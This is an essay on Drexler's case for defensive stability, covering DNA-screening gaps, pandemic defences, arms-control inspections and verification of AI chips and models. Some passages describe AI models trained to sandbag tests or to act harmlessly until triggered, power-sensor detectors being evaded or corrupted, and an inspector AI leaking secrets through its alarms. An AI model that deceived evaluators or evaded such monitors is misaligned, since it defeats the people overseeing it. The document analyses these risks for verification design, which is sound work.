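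*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screen and nine tenths of those recognise a dangerous order, a buyer who picks a provider at random has a 72 per cent chance of failing, but one who knows which companies don't screen will always succeed. This is why Sentinel Bio also wants public information not to reveal which providers might let an order through.

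AI can also make nucleic acid screening software less effective. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), published in *Science*, tested the software against AI-generated variants of hazardous proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that there were more than 75,000 variants. Thousands went undetected before the software was repaired. Afterwards it caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous variants, according to GlobalSpec. The variants were computer predictions, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful in reality.

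This is the red-team loop applied to a defence that companies already use. The risk from the remaining 3 per cent depends partly on what happens after a provider flags an order. If each dangerous order has an independent 3 per cent chance of passing, a buyer who can try ten times without consequences has about a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the first flagged order leads to an investigation that stops the buyer, the chance stays at 3 per cent.

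Screening is weaker against dangerous proteins that resemble nothing in the databases. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says predicting such proteins will be a significant challenge.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States has changed course several times. As *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts, the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, later made screening a condition of federal funding, and withdrew that requirement in 2025. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes in detail:

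- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code. They also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about any order the screening flags, and store their records for eight years or more.
- A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
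- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and run red-team tests on screeners and suppliers.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could revise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that its duties apply to suppliers and customers, not necessarily to the developers of AI design tools. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and other signatories had asked Congress to make screening mandatory for everyone. Bills in both chambers would move toward that requirement, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early in its term.

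The European Union has not yet adopted its Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025. The Act would create screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and benchtop synthesisers, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The proposal's text, in a document from the Council of the EU, describes existing national rules as "divergent or absent". Full negotiations hadn't begun by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. Austrian legislators were still debating the proposal on 7 October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026).

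China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers and no mandatory national screening system, according to ChinaTalk. Two large Chinese-linked firms, BGI and GenScript, belong to an industry group whose members promise to screen. Parts of China's Biosecurity Law could plausibly support mandatory screening.

Neither government has to wait for the other, because a state that screens DNA orders makes itself safer even if its rival does nothing. Under an arms-control agreement, by contrast, a state that secretly keeps its missiles gains an advantage over one that gives them up. ChinaTalk calls this approach to screening "demonstrated cooperation", in which each side does something it already wants to do and shows the other evidence of it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds that American rules could spread through trade, because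 foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep access to the American market.

### Monitoring gene synthesis everywhere

In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler imagines a much more extensive defence. Even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it had begun, he writes, advanced AI could "monitor gene synthesis everywhere" and intervene before anyone made the pathogen.

Checking orders sent to companies would be the easiest part of complete coverage. Every benchtop synthesiser would also have to report to a monitor, and someone would have to look for machines that didn't. That search could require access to private laboratories, purchase records and chemical deliveries.

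Drexler admits that this much power to intervene "immediately suggests dystopian prospects". He replies that such prospects have many other possible sources, and that any realistic way of governing transparency and power will need advanced AI. This doesn't show that people could control this particular system. A government that can see into every laboratory could copy a foreign company's drug designs, or stop a dissident scientist's work by calling it dangerous. According to ChinaTalk, China may find customer checks easier because the state already does something similar for most of its population. That capacity would also make the checks easier to abuse.

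Narrower monitoring would reduce the danger. A screener might tell officials only that an order had matched a list, and withhold the sequence and the customer's name until a court approved their release. Tools that limit surveillance in this way would also help with weapons inspections.

A monitor run by governments would be least reliable at detecting governments' own weapons programmes. The Soviet Union kept a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. Other layers of defence therefore have to work even when prevention fails.

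### Early detection

Doctors often notice a new disease only after many people have become ill. Testing sewage can reveal it sooner, because people may shed a virus before they feel sick or without seeing a doctor. Suppose infections double every three days, clinics notice an outbreak when 1 per cent of a city has caught the disease, and sewage tests detect it at 0.01 per cent. The sewage tests give about twenty days' more warning.

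Sewage samples give early warning of an outbreak only if someone tests them for the right pathogen in time. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered a booster to every child in the city aged one to nine. In Rockland County, near New York, doctors diagnosed polio in a paralysed young man that year before anyone had found the virus in sewage. Tests of stored samples then showed that it had been there for weeks.

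Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can in principle reveal an unknown virus, but it costs more than testing for a single virus, and analysts still have to recognise that an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous. Sewage tests can also miss a pathogen that people shed in very small amounts. Detection prevents infections only by giving people time to use the other layers of defence, so it is of little use if they have no masks.

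### Masks and clean indoor air

An N95 mask filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles close to the size that gets through most easily. A close-fitting reusable half-mask with replaceable filters costs a few tens of dollars and can last for months or longer. At $30 each, one for every American would cost about $10 billion. According to ChinaTalk, COVID-19 cost the American economy roughly $26 billion a day at its peak.

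Masks fail when they fit badly, when people take them off to eat or sleep, and when there aren't enough. The United States entered 2020 with about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks officials thought it would need in a severe pandemic. Masks also do little against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

Clean indoor air protects people who aren't wearing a mask. Ventilation replaces contaminated air, filters remove particles, and some ultraviolet lamps inactivate microbes. If a room gets two changes of clean air an hour, adding filters equivalent to six more eventually cuts the amount of virus in the air to about a quarter. Cleaning the air does less for two people talking face to face, because one breathes in the other's breath before it mixes with the rest of the air. A portable filter costs a few hundred dollars and works the same day, but refitting a country's schools,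 offices and public transport would take years.

These layers can tolerate gaps that would ruin screening. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, even though some infections still get through. Suppose masks prevent half of all infections and clean air prevents half of the rest:

| People each case infects without protection | With masks | With masks and clean air |
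|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 |

The two together would end an outbreak in the first two rows. In the others they would slow it, but people would need better masks or additional measures to end it. The threshold doesn't apply to anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person, though filters can still protect people from inhaling it.

Masks and clean air suit defensive stability unusually well because they block a route of infection and don't depend on recognising the pathogen. An attacker might redesign a virus to evade a database or a vaccine, but masks and filters would still work against it if it spread through the air. Filters can't be turned into weapons, so a rival has little reason to fear a factory that makes them. Clean air also reduces ordinary illness, which gives governments a reason to pay for it even if nobody attacks.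 For these reasons, people who want protective technologies developed ahead of dangerous ones often cite masks and clean air.

Even defences against pathogens could make aggression less risky, because a state whose own people were well protected might worry less about a disease it released spreading back to them. But masks are cheap enough for its rivals to buy too, and wide protection on both sides would make such an attack much less useful.

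### Rapid vaccines

Vaccines can end the need for the cruder measures, but they arrive later. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the publication. Most of the time went on trials and manufacturing. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants to cut the process to 100 days.

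Unchecked, an outbreak that doubles every three days would double 33 times in the hundred days before the vaccine was ready, enough to go from one case to everyone on Earth. If masks, clean air and other precautions stretched the doubling time to twenty days, cases would grow only 32-fold in that time.

Production and delivery cause further delays. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine. Greater implementation capacity could help a great deal here, since the work largely consists of building factories and supplying clinics, but it might not solve the scientific problem of developing a vaccine. For example, researchers identified HIV in 1983 and still have no effective vaccine against it.

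Vaccines also reassure rivals less than masks do. A state that secretly developed a pathogen and vaccinated its own people would remove one of the main reasons not to use it, and the early stages of that work could look much like preparation for a natural outbreak. To calm such fears, a government could publish its vaccine designs and help other countries produce the vaccines, so that its own population wouldn't be the only one protected.

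## Verifying that a rival's forces are defensive

A government that opens its air defences to a rival's inspectors risks making itself easier to attack, whereas it can publish a vaccine's design without that risk. Inspectors who count interceptors to make sure that none is a disguised strike missile also learn how many missiles would exhaust them, and if they visit every launcher, they learn where to aim an attack.

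In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because a rival would learn too much from inspecting them. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

### Enough to catch a cheat, too little to help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. A deal between them requires monitoring that is transparent enough that the state wouldn't gain by cheating, but secure enough that the rival would rather keep the deal than use what it learns to attack or to arm more effectively.

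A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the requirements conflict. If a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 5 by being caught, it can expect to gain from cheating unless the chance of detection is above two thirds. But its rival will attack if inspections raise the rival's chance of a successful strike above 20 per cent.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Rival's chance of a successful strike | Result |
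|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 40% | 10% | Cheating pays |
| Sensors at factory gates | 75% | 15% | A deal can hold |
| Inspectors anywhere, at any time | 95% | 35% | The rival attacks |

If nobody can devise an arrangement like the one in the middle row, the two states can't make a deal, even though both would save money by not arming. But Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Even rivals who distrust each other completely could then limit their weapons, so the design of inspections matters a lot.

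Iraq was an extreme case of the conflict between inspection and security. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden his weapons programmes and also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

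Inspections can also reveal weakness to a friend. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty without inspections, because spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted. Its First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend France.

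These cases fit the theory well, though they don't show how often the trade-off was decisive. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they examine account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures only the size of the races. Some of the governments involved might have kept arming even with a perfect inspection system.

### What rivals have accepted

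The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of at night, so the two governments needed inspectors on the ground. In the early talks the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories.

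According to Coe and Vaynman, a narrower design saved the inspections. The United States proposed continuous access to one production plant, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how permitted missiles worked. Both governments understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged that the chance of detection was high enough and the loss of secrets small enough.

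The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, also assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose canister was big enough to hide a banned SS-20. American inspectors lived beside the plant, measured what came out and X-rayed part of each SS-25. They could look inside a canister no more than eight times a year. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah on similar terms. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

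Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, and the treaty later collapsed over a missile they had not covered. The United States accused Russia of building a cruise missile, the 9M729, that could fly farther than 500 km. Russia denied it and in January 2019 displayed the missile's launch canister to journalists and foreign officers. The display didn't resolve the dispute, because the outside of a canister doesn't show how much fuel the missile carries. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August. Inspectors can more easily confirm that a type of missile has been eliminated than determine how far an existing missile can fly.

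Aerial photography took longer to agree on. Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. *Security without Dystopia* lists such flights among the arrangements that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted, but governments signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its members flew more than 1,500 missions under these rules:

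- Each country had to accept only a fixed number of flights a year.
- The visitors gave 72 hours' notice, and officials from the host country flew with them.
- Cameras could show details no smaller than 30 cm, enough to tell a tank from a truck.
- Any member could obtain copies of the photographs.

The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left the following year.

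The INF inspections are the better evidence for Drexler's plan, because the two governments accepted them while each still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. But neither treaty required a state to reveal how well its defences worked, and verifying a shift to defence would require states to come much closer to doing so.

### An inspection at an interceptor factory

Both treaties let a rival learn some things and not others. Drexler's structured transparency would do this with more tools and finer control. A hypothetical factory shows how the tools fit together.

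Suppose two states have agreed to build as many short-range interceptors as they like but no missile with a range above 50 km. Each wants to know that no long-range missile leaves the other's factories, but also wants to hide how its own interceptors find their targets, how many it makes and where it sends them.

1. **Collection.** Sensors at the factory's only gate weigh and X-ray every crate. They send the data to a sealed computer on the site, which can pass only short, agreed messages to the outside.
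2. **Automated pattern detection.** An AI system on that computer compares each missile with an approved example. It also looks for patterns that no single crate would reveal. If an interceptor needs 30 kg of propellant, and the factory receives 60 tonnes in a month when only 1,000 interceptors leave, half the propellant is unaccounted for.
3. **Redaction.** The system removes serial numbers, destinations and images of the guidance equipment from its reports. The rival learns that one crate held too large a motor and nothing else about it.
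4. **Filters on questions.** The rival may ask whether any motor held more than 40 kg of propellant. The computer refuses questions about guidance.
5. **Limits on the number of questions.** Permitted questions can add up to a secret. If the factory makes fewer than 1,000 interceptors a month, ten questions of the form "more than 500?" are enough to find the exact number. Three questions leave about 125 possibilities.
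6. **Time windows.** The system reports a suspected violation at once but releases production totals a year late, when they give less help to someone planning an attack.
7. **Approval by several parties.** Seeing the X-ray of a suspicious crate requires two of three electronic keys. The owner, the rival and a neutral country hold one each, so the rival can't browse alone and the owner can't block an investigation that the neutral country supports.

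The last step is risky for the owner because the rival and the neutral country could combine their keys to see everything. Engineers could reduce the risk by giving each crate its own set of keys and limiting how many crates anyone may open in a year, much as the INF Treaty limited the opening of canisters.

This inspection would be much less intrusive than having a team of officers walk round the factory, but it would miss anything the owner did elsewhere, such as fitting larger motors at a depot or running an undeclared second factory. The rival would still need satellites, spies and occasional checks on interceptors already in service.

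Drexler notes that banks, census offices and hospitals already use several of these tools. Those institutions operate under a government that can punish abuse, but no court could force either of two great powers to hand over its key. Drexler accepts that complexity, reliability and trust become harder problems as such systems grow.

### How much time inspectors have

An inspection system must detect a breakout early enough for the victim to respond. A breakout is a rapid build-up of forbidden forces by a state that leaves or cheats on an agreement. Suppose an agreement caps each side's attacking forces at 10 units, because defences can withstand only a limited attack. If an attacking force becomes dangerous at 20 units, a cheating state that starts at the cap and adds 5 units a month will reach that level in two months.

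If inspectors check once a month and each check has a 70 per cent chance of detecting the build-up, each has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, if their errors are independent. Changing one feature at a time has large effects:

| Case | Time until the force is dangerous | Monthly checks by then | Chance that every check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
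| Original example | 2 months | 2 | 9% |
| Cap of 5 instead of 10 | 3 months | 3 | 2.7% |
| Better defences raise the danger point to 40 | 6 months | 6 | 0.07% |
| Cheat hid 5 extra units before the agreement | 1 month | 1 | 30% |
| Factories can add 20 units a month | Half a month | 0 | 100% |

Stronger defences give inspectors more time, but faster production reduces it. If production reached 20 units a month, inspectors would have to check every week to return the chance of missing a breakout to 9 per cent. Drexler hopes implementation capacity will make mass defence affordable, but that capacity would also make nearly continuous monitoring necessary, which tends to reveal more secrets.

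The 9 per cent figure is optimistic in two ways. In the original example, the second check comes just as the force becomes dangerous, so a victim that needs a month to strengthen its defences can use only the first check, which misses 30 per cent of the time. Both checks may also fail for the same reason. If the cheat is building missiles in a tunnel that inspectors don't know about, the second check will miss them too.

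More checks also bring more false alarms. If each monthly check wrongly reports cheating 5 per cent of the time, there is a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The two governments need an agreed way to investigate alarms, or officials will learn either to ignore them or to treat a sensor fault as evidence that the rival is preparing for war.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

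A long-range missile is as big as a lorry, and a state normally has to test it in flights that others can track. Software can cross a border in seconds without being visible to satellites. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons. Much of the most useful software also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology.

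A drone's hardware may look the same whether the drone hunts other drones or bombs a power station. An inspector can check which program it is running by comparing a digital fingerprint of the code with that of an approved version, but this check can't show what the owner will load later. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that a secure chip inside a military drone could prove which limits the drone's software places on its behaviour. They call this speculative because the owner might swap the chip when a war begins, which is very difficult to prevent.

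AI models are also harder to inspect than ordinary programs. Inspectors can, at least in principle, read an ordinary program line by line, but they can't simply read what a large model does from its billions of numbers, so they would have to test it. A developer could train the model to do badly on the tests, or to behave harmlessly until it receives a certain signal. Petrie and colleagues regard designing tests that withstand such deception as a very difficult open problem.

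Inspecting a model closely can also give the inspector a chance to steal it. An inspector can't take a missile away after examining it, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Anyone with full access could copy it, so the trade-off between transparency and security is unusually severe.

A physical limit, such as a small motor, avoids these problems. Where the hardware has no such limit, inspectors might instead examine the computers that train and run the AI.

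### Finding and watching AI chips

Training a powerful model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements by controlling these chips. It divides the work into three jobs: watching the chips in known data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips.

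Searching for hidden chips is expected to be the first verification method to fail, because as AI becomes more efficient, a violation requires fewer chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller sites look much like other buildings. Epoch AI, a research group, looked only for large sites and located ones holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to specific companies that owned them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

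New chips are easier to track because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. A registry that tracked every new chip from the factory onward would at least stop the hidden stock of chips from growing.

Even a small hidden stock of chips could matter, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checks on how people use chips give high confidence only if they cover virtually all the relevant clusters. A state could train a model openly for civilian purposes, then run it on computers that no inspector had seen to plan an attack.

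By late 2026, the main ways of checking known chips ranged from established practice to designs on paper:

| Method | What it could show | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are there | Usable now, but labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Timing a chip's replies | Its approximate location | New method |
| Sensors on power cables | Whether a chip is training a model | Tests on single chips |
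| Recording network traffic | Whether declared work matches the data going in and out | Detailed design |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Many facts about the work, without revealing the model | Research; no proven protection against states |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it cites a finding that the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, aren't yet feasible. Inspectors can supplement visits by timing how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes as a new but non-invasive method. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. Because the signal must travel both ways, a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can be no more than 600 km from the server, provided it holds a secret key that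 stops another machine from answering for it.

### Tests with power sensors

A sensor clamped round a power cable measures what a chip is doing without relying on the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their system distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

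The researchers then disguised AI training in four ways and tested each disguise against a detector that had learned only from the other three. The detector caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises, but between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth. An additional rule raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, a substantial handicap even for a cheat that escaped detection.

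In November, Kimpson reversed the approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). His detector learned only what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, so he didn't have to predict how someone might cheat. It caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

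That is an excellent result for one chip, but a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day at the same rate, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. More troublingly, Kimpson found that if the owner corrupts the initial recording of permitted work, the detector may miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors can test the detector with training that they run themselves, but in his experiments this exposed only some of the corrupted detectors. He used a small model and did not test an owner who kept adjusting the disguise in response to the detector.

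*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter also can't show by itself that the declared computation took place. Neither experiment tried to distinguish defence from attack. A model that searches a country's own air defences for weaknesses may use the same chips in much the same way as one that searches a neighbour's. Power sensors could enforce a limit on how much AI training a state does, but they couldn't show that the training was for defence.

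### Checking the work without seeing it

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on the centre's cables would turn each piece of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The owner would keep the data, and the rival would receive only the hashes. Later the rival could pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to send the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation and checks the result.

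If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. Random checks work much less well against a rare but important lie, and would almost certainly miss one page of military plans among a billion records. The design also assumes that inspectors have already confirmed that no other cable or transmitter carries data out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

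Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would build the checking into the AI hardware. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a sealed case holds an AI chip and a second "guarantee processor", which monitors everything that goes in or out of the chip. The guarantee processors in a data centre could jointly certify that a model used less than an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing the exact amount or the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase the secret keys that make its certificates credible, and could also destroy the chip.

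The same device could enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training project unless several governments consent. Its owners would have to install regular updates, perhaps every three months, or it would stop working. These updates would allow the rules to be adapted, but a government might reasonably hesitate to depend on chips that its rivals could help switch off.

FlexHEGs remained mostly a proposal. The second part of the original study, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), lists the tamper-evident case, the trustworthy processor and automated checking as future projects. IFP, an American think tank, has called for a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) reported estimates from leading firms that protection against tampering by well-resourced states would take 18 months to four years to develop.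 Even if it took only 18 months, existing chips would lack this protection, and a state that cheated in the first years of an agreement would use those chips.

### Trusting an inspector that is partly a machine

The traditional way around the trade-off between transparency and security is a neutral inspector who sees everything and reports only violations. Coe and Vaynman explain that this often fails because each side may suspect that the inspector is biased or that the rival has infiltrated the inspection team, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. A sealed AI system can't be bribed or recruited as a spy, but somebody has to build it, train it and connect it to sensors, and each step gives a rival a chance to interfere.

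*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests several ways for rivals to trust a shared device. They could design it together and make engineers justify every choice, which would make a deliberate weakness harder to hide. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different answers. Inspectors would also take apart finished devices chosen at random. If a factory had slipped in 1,000 rigged devices and inspectors examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if there were only one rigged device, which might be enough to steal a model, their chance of finding it would be only 0.1 per cent.

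The interceptor factory could use the same principle of duplication, with each government supplying its own AI model to examine the same data. If each model misses 10 per cent of violations and wrongly reports 2 per cent of innocent crates, the rule for combining their answers has a large effect:

| Rule | Violations missed | Innocent crates reported |
|---|---|---|
| Either model can raise an alarm | 1% | About 4% |
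| Both must agree | 19% | 0.04% |

These figures assume that the models make independent mistakes, which is more plausible if the two countries train them separately. The rival will insist that either model be able to raise an alarm alone, since the owner's model might be designed to stay silent. The owner will worry about false accusations. A sensible compromise is to let either model trigger a closer inspection of the crate but require stronger evidence before anyone declares a violation.

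The rival's model could also smuggle out secrets through its alarms. Its choice of which of 1,000 crates to report could convey as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. The owner could limit the number of alarms and have the sealed computer shuffle the crate numbers before the model sees them, so that its choice no longer carried a message.

Good models are no help if the sensor data is false. The rival could build ten identical X-ray machines and let the owner choose one at random to install and take the other nine apart. If the rival had hidden a transmitter in one machine, the owner would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. The owner might also try to feed the computer old images of harmless crates. To catch this, the inspectors could occasionally send a dummy long-range missile through the gate without warning the people who run the system. If the system detects 30 dummies in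 a row, the inspectors can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten violations of that kind, though they would learn little about violations that don't resemble the dummies.

In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler advises making the design, construction and operation of the inspection system as transparent as possible to everyone who depends on it. This is harder with AI than with an X-ray machine, because a cheater could test ways of evading a published model until one worked. Each government could publish a general description of how its model works and let its rival test the model in a sealed room, while keeping the final version secret.

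The models would also need updates as methods of cheating changed, and each update would give its maker a new chance to insert a weakness. The old and new versions could run side by side for several months, with people from both countries examining every case where the two versions gave different results. But if a breakout took only two weeks, both governments would be under pressure to act on an alarm before anyone had finished examining it.

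## Whether rival states would turn to defence

Good inspections can help governments keep an agreement, but governments also need a reason to want one. Drexler thinks rival great powers could come to want one even if they trust each other no more than they do now. He expects a race for military superiority to look increasingly dangerous, and the gains from winning it to look less important.

### Why nobody can count on winning

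In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler gives several reasons why neither side can be sure that it is ahead:

- New algorithms reduce the computing power that a capable model needs, so a rival's stock of chips is a poor guide to its progress.
- AI is speeding up AI research, which makes sudden leaps more likely.
- Neither government knows what the other has stolen. The Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon spent years inside critical American infrastructure before their discovery in 2023.
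- A lead in the laboratory may not bring victory in war, where new weapons have often surprised the armies that used them.

A clear lead would be no safer, because the losing side might attack first. For example, it might explode a nuclear weapon high above the sea off its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could wreck data centres far inland without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that its rival would respond in kind and go no further.

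Opinions about the race in late 2026 differ. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

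This supports Drexler's view that the outcome is hard to predict, but it also exposes a weakness in his argument, because uncertainty discourages a race only if governments recognise it. If each government believes its own optimists, both may race because each expects to win.

### Planning now for a late pivot

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler places the pivot "late in the game, but before a crisis". Until then, analysts would study defensive systems and inspections, consider how national interests might change, and build contacts with experts in rival countries. None of this work requires a president's approval, and, as he points out in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, leaders can later adopt plans they never commissioned.

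Drexler's scenario begins with such studies and informal talks. Governments then reconsider their strategy because of growing uncertainty, and they change their forces quickly under inspection. He thinks this change could take years rather than decades, or possibly only months. In the end the great powers are still independent and still have disputes, but the disputes no longer threaten their existence.

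The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe gives this some support. Once Soviet policy had changed, negotiators agreed on the treaty in only about twenty months. The long, failed talks that came earlier presumably helped, since officials had already spent years arguing about what to count. But those talks didn't cause the change in Soviet policy, and plans for a late pivot could go unused for just as long before a government wants them.

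Waiting also has drawbacks. Each missile a state builds before the pivot is one more that defences must later stop or that inspectors must watch the state destroy. The right moment to pivot is after the danger is obvious but before a crisis, and it may be easy to recognise only afterwards.

### The order in which capabilities arrive

Drexler is willing to predict the order of AI's main contributions to defence, though not the dates. He bases it on which capabilities depend on which:

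1. **Provably secure software**, because AI is improving fastest at coding and proving theorems.
2. **Structured transparency**, because inspection systems need software that both sides can trust.
3. **Enormous productive capacity**, because manufacturing is harder to develop than software or sensors.
4. **Rapid design, deployment and adaptation of new systems at scale**, which depends on that productive capacity.
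5. **Overwhelming deployment of verifiably defensive systems**, which depends on everything before it.

He adds that very fast progress could shorten the whole sequence without changing the order.

The dependencies are plausible, but they apply less to attack. A state that wants to build 100,000 missiles needs the factories in the third step but not inspection systems that its rival trusts, so it could be ready for a large-scale attack before anyone can defend against one. The period between mass production and mass defence could therefore be the most dangerous part of the transition.

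Drexler's order offers a way to reduce this danger, because inspection tools should arrive before the factories. Governments could use them to agree on limits while production is still slow and a breakout would take years. If they wait until the factories are running, inspectors may have only weeks to catch cheating. A late pivot should therefore probably begin earlier than its name suggests, with limits on attacking forces in place before the third step.

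### What Drexler's payoff table implies

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler scores the choice between seeking mutual defence and seeking dominance:

| | Rival seeks mutual defence | Rival seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **State seeks mutual defence** | 95 for each | −100 for the state, 100 for the rival |
| **State seeks dominance** | 100 for the state, −100 for the rival | Uncertain: 100 or −100 for each |

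He argues that informed, rational states that trusted each other would choose mutual defence. In his view, states currently don't consider it because they assume defence can't work. No state willingly accepts subordination either, so a race seems to them the only realistic option.

But on these scores, convincing governments that defence works would not be enough. If the rival seeks mutual defence, a state scores 100 by seeking dominance and only 95 by cooperating. If the rival seeks dominance, a state that cooperates scores −100, while one that also seeks dominance enters a race it has some chance of winning. In a single round without inspections, each state does better by seeking dominance whatever the other does, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

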